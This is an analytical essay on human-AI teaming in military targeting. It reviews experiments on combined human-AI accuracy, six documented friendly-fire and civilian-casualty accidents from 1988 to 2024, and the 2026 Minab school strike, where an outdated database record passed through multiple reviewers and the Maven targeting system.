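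Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. When the task was to choose between fixed options, such as deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher, they did worse than the better one by 0.27. The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

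In a study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people and an AI working together did better than either alone on one task but not on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong.

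Suppose a program correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 vehicles as launchers or other vehicles, an analyst correctly classifies 750, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree about 300 vehicles, of which the program is right about 225 and the analyst about 75. If the analyst has the final say and sides with the program in a random half of the disagreements, together they classify 825 vehicles correctly. That is better than the analyst alone but worse than the program alone, as in the average experiment. To beat the program, the analyst must be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it.

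An analyst who is more accurate than the program loses accuracy by trusting it too much. Holbrook's students were right 72 per cent of the time on their own, and advice no better than chance lowered that to about 63 per cent over all rounds.

An army often won't know whether its analysts or its software are better at a task, so it can't simply use whichever is better. It would have to test each alone and both together, and repeat the tests when the software or the conditions change. The experiments in the meta-analysis used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. If software has since overtaken people at more of these tasks, combinations in which a person always makes the final decision would more often do worse than the software alone.

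Changing the person's job could avoid some of the loss. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that people and AI did different parts. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but with so few experiments that gain could easily be due to chance. The circuit-board inspection also supports dividing the work, since a person who only searches for missed defects can't reject the ones the machine has found. For launchers, though, an analyst who could only add to the detector's alerts would leave all 999 false alerts in place.

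Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same 74 papers and suggests this may be because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Explanations were associated with gains when participants also found out whether the answers were right, and with losses when they did not. This comparison is between different experiments, so something else about them might explain the result.

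Feedback of this kind would help most if it showed where the software fails. Analysts who know only that the program is right 90 per cent of the time cannot pick out the 75 disagreements in which to overrule it. If they also know that it confuses launchers with farm machinery in snow, they can start with those cases.

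## What accident investigations found

Accident investigators, unlike most experimenters, study trained crews in real operations, and they can often reconstruct what each person knew from recordings and interviews. Six American accidents are well enough documented to compare. Three mainly involved human decisions: the shootdown of two helicopters over Iraq in 1994, an airstrike in Uruzgan in 2010 and a drone strike in Kabul in 2021. The other three involved automated weapon systems: USS Vincennes in 1988, the Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024. In all six, the crews attacked aircraft or vehicles they had to identify during the operation, so the cases resemble the truck more than the compound.

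### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft belonged to the same coalition mission, which protected Iraqi Kurds and kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area. The Air Force investigated, and Congress later asked its audit agency, the GAO, to review the investigation. The GAO's report, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), draws partly on interviews with more than 160 people.

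The crew of an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, was supposed to control the mission's flights and identify unknown aircraft. The crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area, but the F-15 pilots did not. The pilots' job was to enter the zone first and search it for hostile aircraft, so they had little reason to expect friendly ones. They found two helicopters on radar, failed to identify them electronically and twice reported this to the AWACS crew, who did not tell them about the Black Hawks.

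The pilots then flew past the helicopters to identify them by sight, as the rules required. Each made a single pass, at a speed, height and distance that made it unlikely he would see any markings. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. His wingman couldn't positively identify them but didn't tell him.

The wingman could have prevented the shootdown by admitting his doubt, and the AWACS crew could have prevented it by passing on what they knew. The Airborne Command Element, which represented the air commander aboard the AWACS, could have ordered the pilots to stop. The Air Force board concluded that the Command Element knew about the intercept, but cited testimony that it had no authority over such encounters. According to GAO, this testimony was wrong, and the board had evidence from better-informed witnesses that the Command Element did have that authority. GAO also found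 that the board's president had wrongly blamed the missing electronic reply on the helicopters' use of an incorrect code.

Snook, an Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, wrote the book *Friendly Fire* about the shootdown. He attributes the AWACS crew's failure to act partly to weak teamwork and partly to responsibility so widely shared that nobody took it. He calls the belief that several watchers automatically provide a backup the fallacy of social redundancy. The crew's inaction resembles the shirking that Sagan described, but they may have been unsure who was responsible for the helicopters rather than unwilling to make an effort.

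Snook's broader explanation is *practical drift*, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Practice seems to have drifted from one rule. The F-15 pilots knew that the mission's orders required them to report an unidentified aircraft to the Command Element, but they didn't do so. A representative of the board told GAO that such reports "may not have been common practice".

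Officials from the mission instead blamed poor discipline among the F-15 pilots, and saw no reason for their hurry to shoot. The two explanations call for different remedies, because punishing two pilots would not have solved the problem if pilots in general had stopped making these reports. But the director of operations had reminded fighter pilots of the requirement about a week before the shootdown, which makes the discipline explanation more plausible. Snook built his theory from this one accident, and one accident is not enough to estimate how often lapsed rules lead to disaster.

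### A convoy in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying Afghan civilians in Uruzgan province. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the US Army, put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

An American special forces team was working in a village in the area, and its commander feared that the vehicles were bringing fighters to attack the team. He depended on others to describe the vehicles. A Predator drone crew in Nevada followed them for more than three hours. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and typed their observations to the crew, who passed information to the ground team by radio.

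The screeners reported what might be children. Members of the drone crew doubted this among themselves, and when they talked with the ground team, "children" became "adolescents". The crew members more readily believed reports of weapons. The commander got the impression that the convoy was carrying fighting-age men. By the time he approved the attack, the vehicles were about 12 kilometres from his troops.

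The screeners had no direct line to the commander. The drone crew could have passed on the screeners' doubts without weakening them, and McHale criticised the crew's reporting as inaccurate and unprofessional. He also blamed the command posts above the ground team, whose staff should have analysed the evidence for the commander but did not.

The people relaying reports in Uruzgan expected an attack, so their changes to the wording tended to go in the same direction rather than sometimes cancelling out. Adding another person with the same expectation would probably have made the report less accurate. A direct line from the screeners to the commander would have removed one place where the wording could change, but he might still have approved the attack after hearing "possible children" together with reports of weapons.

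### A white Corolla in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the strike team was trying to prevent another attack. Intelligence had linked the threat to a white Toyota Corolla, and the team followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the team misread his errands as preparations for a bombing.

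Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, attributed the strike to execution errors combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought people could easily miss the child if they weren't looking for one.

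Eight hours of watching may even have made the team more confident in its mistake. Suppose the odds that a given white Corolla carries a bomb are 1 to 1,000, and that each suspicious-looking stop is twice as likely if the driver is a bomber. Ten independent stops would raise the odds to about even, because doubling ten times multiplies them by 1,024. But if the driver makes all ten stops because he delivers things for an employer, they amount to little more than one piece of evidence, and the odds are still only about 1 to 500. (These numbers are invented.)

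Anyone on the team who noticed the child or proposed an innocent explanation might have stopped the strike. The team had enough people, but they shared an interpretation, like the groups in Kertzer's experiments on foreign-policy decisions. Said recommended a "red team" whose job is to challenge the main interpretation. A red team is more promising than another person with the same job, but if it saw only the same video, it still wouldn't have known who employed Ahmadi.

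### The airliner and the cruiser

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had gone there to investigate reports of Iranian speedboats attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft, helps classify them and matches weapons to targets. The official investigation, known as the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. Its data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, but the crew reported it descending towards the ship.

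Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* reviews several explanations. The Navy's investigators emphasised "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously misread evidence that doesn't fit. Later researchers put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. The screens showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. They may also have mistaken the aircraft's distance, which was falling, for its altitude.

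Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway's reconstruction suggests another possibility, that the Vincennes crew received data about the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes had labelled the airliner as track 4474, and a nearby American ship had labelled it 4131. The computer kept 4131 for the airliner and apparently gave 4474 to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When somebody on the Vincennes asked for an update on 4474, they would have received correct data about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

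More vigilance might have helped against scenario fulfilment, but it would have done much less against the reused track number, because an operator who carefully checked 4474 would have seen another aircraft's altitude. An automatic alert that the number had changed would probably have helped more. The captain or another officer could have stopped the attack by asking why the reports of a descent disagreed with the altitude display, but only if somebody was looking at the right track.

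The evidence Ding assembles suggests that the crew misunderstood the machine rather than distrusted it, which fits poorly with Kahn and colleagues' account that the crew rejected a correct identification.

### The Patriot and its second mistake

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. About ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

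The system had wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. British investigators estimated that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. According to a Breaking Defense article that draws on the Army psychologist John Hawley, the battery was in automatic mode, in which the system fired unless somebody overrode it.

Part of the Patriot software came from an older system for shooting down nuclear missiles high in the atmosphere. Almost everything there would be hostile, and missing one warhead could kill millions, so it made sense to favour shooting. But the Patriot was used lower down, where the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. Neither the operators nor the Army's leaders understood that the software still favoured shooting, and the Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave them little reason to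 question it.

The crew could have overridden the system, but they had little time and little information that contradicted the classification. Ding therefore doubts that more experienced operators would have substantially reduced the risk. People who knew about the fault could have acted much earlier. Testers had found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in operators' training.

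After the Tornado's loss, the Army tried to give people more control. It put the launchers on standby so that they wouldn't fire automatically, but left the software in automatic mode to keep tracking threats. Then the system reported an incoming missile that didn't exist. Ding attributes such "ghost tracks" to several Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft. An officer ordered "bring your launchers to ready", meaning that the crews should prepare to fire. Carrying out the order reconnected the launchers to the fire-control computer, which was still in automatic mode, and they fired.

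The second arrangement formally had a human in the loop, because no missile could launch until a person brought the launchers to ready. But the officer who ordered the launchers to ready didn't know that this amounted to permission to fire. Another approver with the same understanding of "ready" would have given the same order.

### Friendly jets over the Red Sea

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking the ships. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit, and a second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), by Hope Hodge Seck in Marine Corps Times, summarises the Navy's 152-page investigation,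 which concluded that the shootdown had been entirely avoidable.

The cruiser normally had two electronic ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, but both had been failing for weeks. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and the Link 16 data network lets ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the operators on duty didn't know the IFF wasn't working. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired, because its helicopter was landing. A radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

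A hidden IFF fault makes the lack of an answer weaker evidence that a contact is a missile. Suppose a working system gets an answer from 99 per cent of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. A missile is then 100 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to give no answer. If a fault cuts the answer rate for friendly aircraft to 80 per cent, a missile is only five times as likely to give none. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will therefore put too much weight on the lack of an answer.

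People had made mistakes before the radar picture became confusing. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen, and had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. They believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, and somebody tagged the two jets as "unknown". The Washington Times (2025) reports that investigators still found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) adds that investigators blamed the crew for trusting the ship's technology too much and not voicing concerns.

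Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". But according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, they also concluded that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. The group lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake.

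The carrier group's lawyer was apparently the first on its staff to notice the problem, after seeing friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Yet Seck reports that the group's battle watch captain, the officer monitoring the fight for the admiral, didn't order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The second missile launched about a minute after the first, and investigators thought the admiral should have prevented that second shot.

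Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that carrier groups use "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior intervenes. Because this is a veto rule and communication was slow and confused that night, the second shot went ahead when no superior intervened.

Eyer also claims that one operator on the cruiser identified the jet from its radar emissions but reported it by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. He says a woman on the carrier broadcast that the jet was friendly but didn't persist. He wrote before the Navy released its report and relied on unnamed sources, so these details are less certain than the investigators' findings.

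### Decisions made years before

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that official reports blame operators for failures that began in procurement. The American armed forces have usually bought software by a "waterfall" process, in which officials specify what the system must do, a contractor designs and builds it, and testing follows near the end. Operators have little say until testing, when changes are expensive.

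Ding describes three ways this leads to accidents. Designers produce displays that are hard to use in combat, nobody finds out how crews will use the system, and known faults remain because it is too late for a redesign.

Matt Jaffe is an unusually good witness on the design of the Aegis system used aboard the USS Vincennes. He served on ships with earlier versions of the system in the Vietnam War, then worked in the mid-1970s for RCA, the company that built Aegis. He argued unsuccessfully for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. By his account, RCA sent the requirements to the Navy, whose representatives came back for one meeting of a few hours.

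During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the battery's software had grown while the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for that long.

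The 2003 Patriot losses fit the third. Problems with identifying friendly aircraft had already appeared in training exercises, and a Defense Science Board task force later said it was puzzled that they had never been robustly fixed. The Army Research Laboratory began by studying whether Patriot operators were alert and disciplined enough. After examining 20 years of the system's development, the laboratory's researchers warned against blaming the operators too much.

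In several of these examples, somebody had foreseen the danger. That is a problem for normal accident theory, which explains disasters by interactions that nobody foresaw. The examples also show a limit to what well-trained crews can achieve, since operators can't redesign a display during combat.

Ding thinks accident boards overlook such causes because their members are usually military operators who want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The Fogarty report mentions the captain of the Vincennes more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. Those counts show where the investigators looked, but not that they were wrong about the captain. A congressional audit of Aegis testing is better evidence for Ding's view. It was published three weeks after the shootdown, but the auditors had finished their interviews in March 1988, so the accident couldn't have influenced what people told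 them. They found many limitations in the tests. Other critics said that crews could often guess when a test threat would appear and from which direction.

His argument is strongest for the Patriot, where testers had found the fault and crews had little chance to correct it. It is weaker for the Vincennes, because other Aegis ships presumably had the same kind of display and didn't shoot down airliners. The display can't be a complete explanation, but it could still have made the mistake much more likely under stress. Researchers could test this by giving crews the same simulated fight with and without Jaffe's indicator.

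Ding also describes a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with software that its own development unit, Kessel Run, had built through repeated rounds of testing with users. When the system struggled with the number of flights, the team made several repairs within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that a mishap would have had different consequences from those in his other cases. A scheduling tool that worked for 17 days is limited evidence about weapons. Ding also didn't look for waterfall systems with good safety records or iterative ones that failed, so his four cases can't show how much the development method changes the accident rate.

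The Gettysburg investigation is an exception to his complaint about accident boards because it covered faulty equipment as well as the crew. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct Aegis deficiencies. Eyer claims that the cruiser's software had significant faults when the ship received it and that nobody told the crew. If he is right, the case closely fits Ding's third route. The Navy officer said only that the service had discovered how widespread the problem was, so it is unclear what its engineers knew before that night.

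### The human and automated cases compared

In most of the cases, somebody or something already held information that could have prevented the attack.

| Case | Information that could have stopped the attack | Where it was | Why it didn't stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Friendly helicopters were in the area | AWACS crew | Nobody told the pilots |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | There might be children in the vehicles | Video screeners | The wording weakened on the way to the commander |
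| Kabul, 2021 | A child was at the site | The team's own video | The team wasn't looking for one |
| Vincennes, 1988 | The aircraft was climbing | Aegis | The crew misread the data or checked the wrong track |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | The aircraft was British | Outside the battery | Electronic identification failed and time was short |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The jets were friendly | People and systems across the carrier group | Warnings went unheard or unheeded |

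In most of these cases, another reviewer would have helped only by giving the person about to shoot the missing information or by noticing what others had overlooked. The AWACS already had a crew and a Command Element, and one more person there who said nothing would have made no difference.

Expectations misled people in both groups. The F-15 pilots expected Iraqi aircraft, the drone crew expected fighters and the crew of the Gettysburg expected cruise missiles. The same thing happened in 1943, long before computers classified aircraft. American gunners at Gela in Sicily fired on their own transport planes, which had arrived just after a German air raid. U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) compares this with the Vincennes and concludes that the gunners "saw what they expected to see". The senior officers who reviewed each of these two accidents recommended no disciplinary action.

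Automation made a bigger difference to how far an error could spread. The drone crew's doubts about the children affected one convoy. The Patriot's identification problems existed before the war and could affect any friendly aircraft in range, and the IFF fault wasn't limited to one cruiser. But the Navy can correct a software fault on every ship, whereas McHale's findings couldn't stop every drone crew from softening unwelcome reports.

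People also had less time in the automated cases, about four minutes on the Vincennes and one minute in the Tornado case. But the two cases with the longest observation, Uruzgan and Kabul, ended just as badly. More time helps only if people use it to look for evidence against their first interpretation.

The effect of silence depended on the rule for firing. The Patriot in automatic mode fired unless someone overrode it, and the Gettysburg's captain could fire unless a superior stopped him. In Iraq, the F-15 pilots made the decision themselves, and the AWACS crew's silence left their mistake uncorrected. If the rules had required active approval, silence would have been harmless in all three cases, but the same requirement could have led to the loss of a ship if a real cruise missile had been approaching.

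None of the six accidents began with an outdated record of a fixed site, so they are poor evidence about the main danger in the compound example. Such records played a part in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and in the Minab school strike.

### The errors that were caught

Investigators usually write long reports about errors that safeguards failed to stop. When a reviewer stops a wrong attack, the staff may only note it in a log or not record it at all. As a result, accident files make every safeguard look ineffective.

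Suppose the staffs of two armies each propose 1,000 wrong targets. Reviewers stop 900 in the first army and 100 in the second. If investigators study every wrong strike, they will write 100 reports about the first army and 900 about the second, all on strikes that reviewers failed to stop. Nobody could tell from a single report which army had the better reviewers.

Accident counts can't show which kind of chain is more error-prone unless we know how many strikes each kind carried out. Suppose an army's chains with three reviewers carried out 30,000 strikes, 60 of them wrong, while its chains with one reviewer carried out 1,000, 20 of them wrong. The larger chains made three times as many errors, but their error rate was 0.2 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the smaller ones. Likewise, we can't tell whether human or automated accidents are more common by picking three of each.

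The Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per launch or per flight. Breaking Defense counts two friendly aircraft among 11 launches, or 18 per cent. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, although in one of them an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. Both percentages measure how often a launch was a mistake. Dividing the two aircraft by the 41,000 sorties in the war's first 30 days instead gives the share of flights that ended in such a mistake, about one in 20,000. Even that figure is imperfect, because many of those flights never came within a Patriot's range.

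Some errors that were caught appear incidentally in these investigations. Shortly before the Black Hawk shootdown, F-15 pilots were intercepting an Iraqi aircraft when the Command Element, worried about a trap, told them to stop. They ignored the instruction at first. The director of operations responded with his reminder about reporting to the Command Element, but the Air Force board never learned of it. The incident would have been useful to the board because it showed that the Command Element could stop an intercept and that pilots might not listen.

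The Gettysburg's crew also tracked a third friendly jet that night and didn't fire at it. The first official statement about the accident mentioned only the jet that was shot down. Public accounts of the investigation give little explanation of why the third crew escaped, though the reason might be as instructive as the causes of the other two shots. The crew may have been lucky and landed in time, or somebody may have spoken up, which would show that a safeguard worked in the same confusion.

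Hindsight adds to the problem because investigators who know that an attack was wrong look for broken rules, tired people and faulty equipment, and they generally find some. The Gettysburg's identification systems had been failing for weeks without a friendly-fire shootdown. To learn how dangerous such faults are, investigators would also have to examine nights when the equipment worked just as badly and no such shootdown happened.

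Wrongly dismissing a real threat leaves even fewer traces. The Patriot failure at Dhahran led to an investigation because the missile got through and killed 28 soldiers. If an analyst dismisses a real launcher and it drives away without firing, probably nobody will find out about the mistake.

Some wrong approvals escape investigation too, because the people responsible believe they hit the right target. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, at first called the Kabul strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake more than two weeks later, after journalists had identified Ahmadi and talked to his family and colleagues. Friendly-fire accidents are much harder to overlook, since an air force notices when one of its own aircraft doesn't return. This may partly explain why four of these six well-documented accidents involved aircraft, even though most people living near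 a war are more likely to be mistaken for an enemy on the ground than in the air.

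## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The missiles hit on a school day, at about 10:45 in the morning according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). More than 150 people died, most of them children. Unlike the six earlier accidents, this strike began with an outdated record of a fixed site, which a series of people trusted.

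### What is established and what officials say

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), ordered it and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command. *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, reported that investigators submitted their work in April. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth meant to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. In mid-November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) still assessed the strike's legality from "the available evidence".

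Almost everything publicly known about the inside of the decision chain comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and the New York Times. Some took part in the investigation but may still have reasons to stress one cause over another. Even a July letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) cites "public reporting" for an early warning about the site. The investigation may also have a gap. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that by mid-July military leaders had not ordered the standard intelligence review, which might have explained why the record stayed wrong for so long.

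The site's history is better established, because anyone can buy the satellite images. In 2013 the school and a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard stood in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg's analysis dates the completion of the walls and entrances to 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

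Physical evidence also suggests that the US fired the missiles. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that, according to an independent weapons inspector, fragments from the site all appeared to come from Tomahawks, which Iran is not known to have. The US government has still not publicly accepted responsibility. Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. That may be true of the land next door, but he did not mention the wall between it and the school.

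The death tolls differ a good deal.

| Source of the count | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, March | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

Only the prosecutor's count, reported by DeCamp (2026) in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, has a full breakdown: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. State media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, which is probably where "nearly 200 dead" comes from. But Military Times reported at least 168 deaths in total, so some outlets may have mistaken the total for the number of children. The prosecutor's figure seems the most reliable because he counted later and by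 category, although he is an official of a country at war. Bloomberg's three extra children may not have been pupils.

### How a correct record became a wrong one

American analysts originally identified the site correctly as belonging to the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Their record became wrong when builders in Minab put up a wall, though no one in the American chain had made a mistake. From then on, the record could be corrected only if someone noticed the change.

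Specialised analysts designate buildings as targets years in advance, with layers of oversight, but may not look at them again until someone considers a strike, according to a former senior defence official in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The records are kept in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes. In 2020 the GAO said MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". Its partly automated replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule.

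In 2019, an intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran saw that the site had changed and noted this in a digital tool. The analyst had independent information, because they had looked at the place and not just at its label. But the tool had no link to MIDB, so the analyst couldn't use it to correct the error, and the remark never reached a commander. According to the New York Times, the analyst also told one other person. At that time there was no strike to stop.

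People familiar with the investigation say that the building came up for review several more times in the following years and that nobody updated the database. It isn't clear who these reviewers were, what pictures they had, or whether they could read the 2019 remark. If they had current pictures and mistook the school for a barracks, they weren't attentive enough. If they saw a school and assumed somebody had already corrected the record, the problem was closer to the shirking that Sagan described.

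Old satellite images don't fully explain the mistake either. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* repeats a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite imagery that was seven years old and didn't show the school. But imagery of that age would date from early 2019 and should have shown the wall, and probably the football pitch too. Perhaps the images were older than reported, or too blurry. Or perhaps they did show signs of a school, but people missed them after reading "naval facility" at the top of the folder.

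The Pentagon had dealt with outdated records before. In the mid-2010s, some of its data on places like Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. From 2017 they did the same for several thousand targets in North Korea, using new satellite pictures and other intelligence. Updating the critical targets took more than a year.

### A few days for a thousand targets

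They had much less time to prepare for Iran. In the weeks before the war, officials added hundreds of new sites to the lists of possible targets, according to press reports summarised in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. American forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

CNN's sources say Pentagon leaders kept pressing for more targets, so analysts had to choose which records to update. They started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most endangered American forces. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds that this left fixed sites largely unverified, some with information more than ten years old.

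Updating mobile targets first makes sense, since a launcher's position may be wrong within hours. But the commanders then attacked unverified fixed sites on the same day, and fixed sites can wait, like the compound in the earlier example. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, made a similar point to Bloomberg, saying that haste is easier to excuse when forces are responding to an attack than when they choose the date and hit targets planned in advance. Waiting would still have had a disadvantage, because the planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond.

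The MIDB and MARS databases both marked Iranian target records as out of date and in need of checking before use. Three people told CNN that senior commanders went ahead anyway, and two of them gave "expediency" as the reason. In KEYT's copy of a later CNN story, the sources link this decision directly to the strike on the school. American officials have neither confirmed nor denied this account. If it is true, the commanders knew that nobody had recently checked many of their targets, though not that this site was a school.

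### Into Maven, and past the reviewers

Staff then entered the site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System, targeting and planning software made by the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. The site was among the recommended targets for the first day. People involved in the investigation say Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. This account comes from Bloomberg's longest report on the investigation, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, in the Los Angeles Times.

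Military Times reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes within Maven. It isn't known whether Claude handled the Minab record. If it did, its draft would not have given a lawyer a second source, because it would have been based on the same record. The New Indian Express notes that the reporting doesn't show that any AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

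After that, reviewers normally include imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders. Former military officials say reviewers also check targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

Vetting, which checks whether the intelligence is right, is still optional under the Pentagon's revised doctrine. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom reportedly did vet targets before the war, so either the vetting didn't include the school or it failed there.

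Before the final decision, officials concluded that the target was lawful, that there was enough intelligence, and that they had taken reasonable steps to protect civilians, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian summary of Bloomberg's report. Investigators found high confidence in the military label all along the chain. But the reviewers seem to have relied on the same database entry, so their agreement would add little evidence that the label was correct. No public account identifies anyone in these last stages who had independent information about the building.

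The launch crew probably had the least chance to notice the error. A Tomahawk flies to the coordinates it is given, so the crew was in much the same position as the F-16 pilot above the clouds.

Reports differ on what the planners meant to hit. CNN describes the base next to the school as the target, while Bloomberg's sources say the school site was on the target list, and a UN fact-finding mission called the school "the intended point of impact". These accounts are compatible if the planners meant to attack the base and their records still listed the school building as part of it. In that case, the missiles hit where they were aimed, and more accurate missiles would not have prevented the deaths.

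### Ten people reduced to one

After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon built up civilian-harm teams, which might have helped at Minab. Their members map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate how many civilians are present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Human Rights Watch (2026) counts these teams among recent improvements, along with the use of several intelligence sources.

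Hegseth then cut the staff of these units by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team fell from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News reports the command later refilled a few posts. Officials involved in the investigation say no one on the team reviewed the Minab site.

The cuts are only part of the reason, because even a team of ten would have missed the school if nobody had consulted it. Review by the team had become routine but wasn't mandatory, and the officials say Centcom also decided not to involve the team in planning and operations.

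But one person could hardly have done the job even if consulted. Suppose the team had to go through 1,000 targets in five twelve-hour days. Ten people dividing the work could spend 36 minutes on each target. One person would have 3.6 minutes, which may be enough to look at a map but not to study how people use a building.

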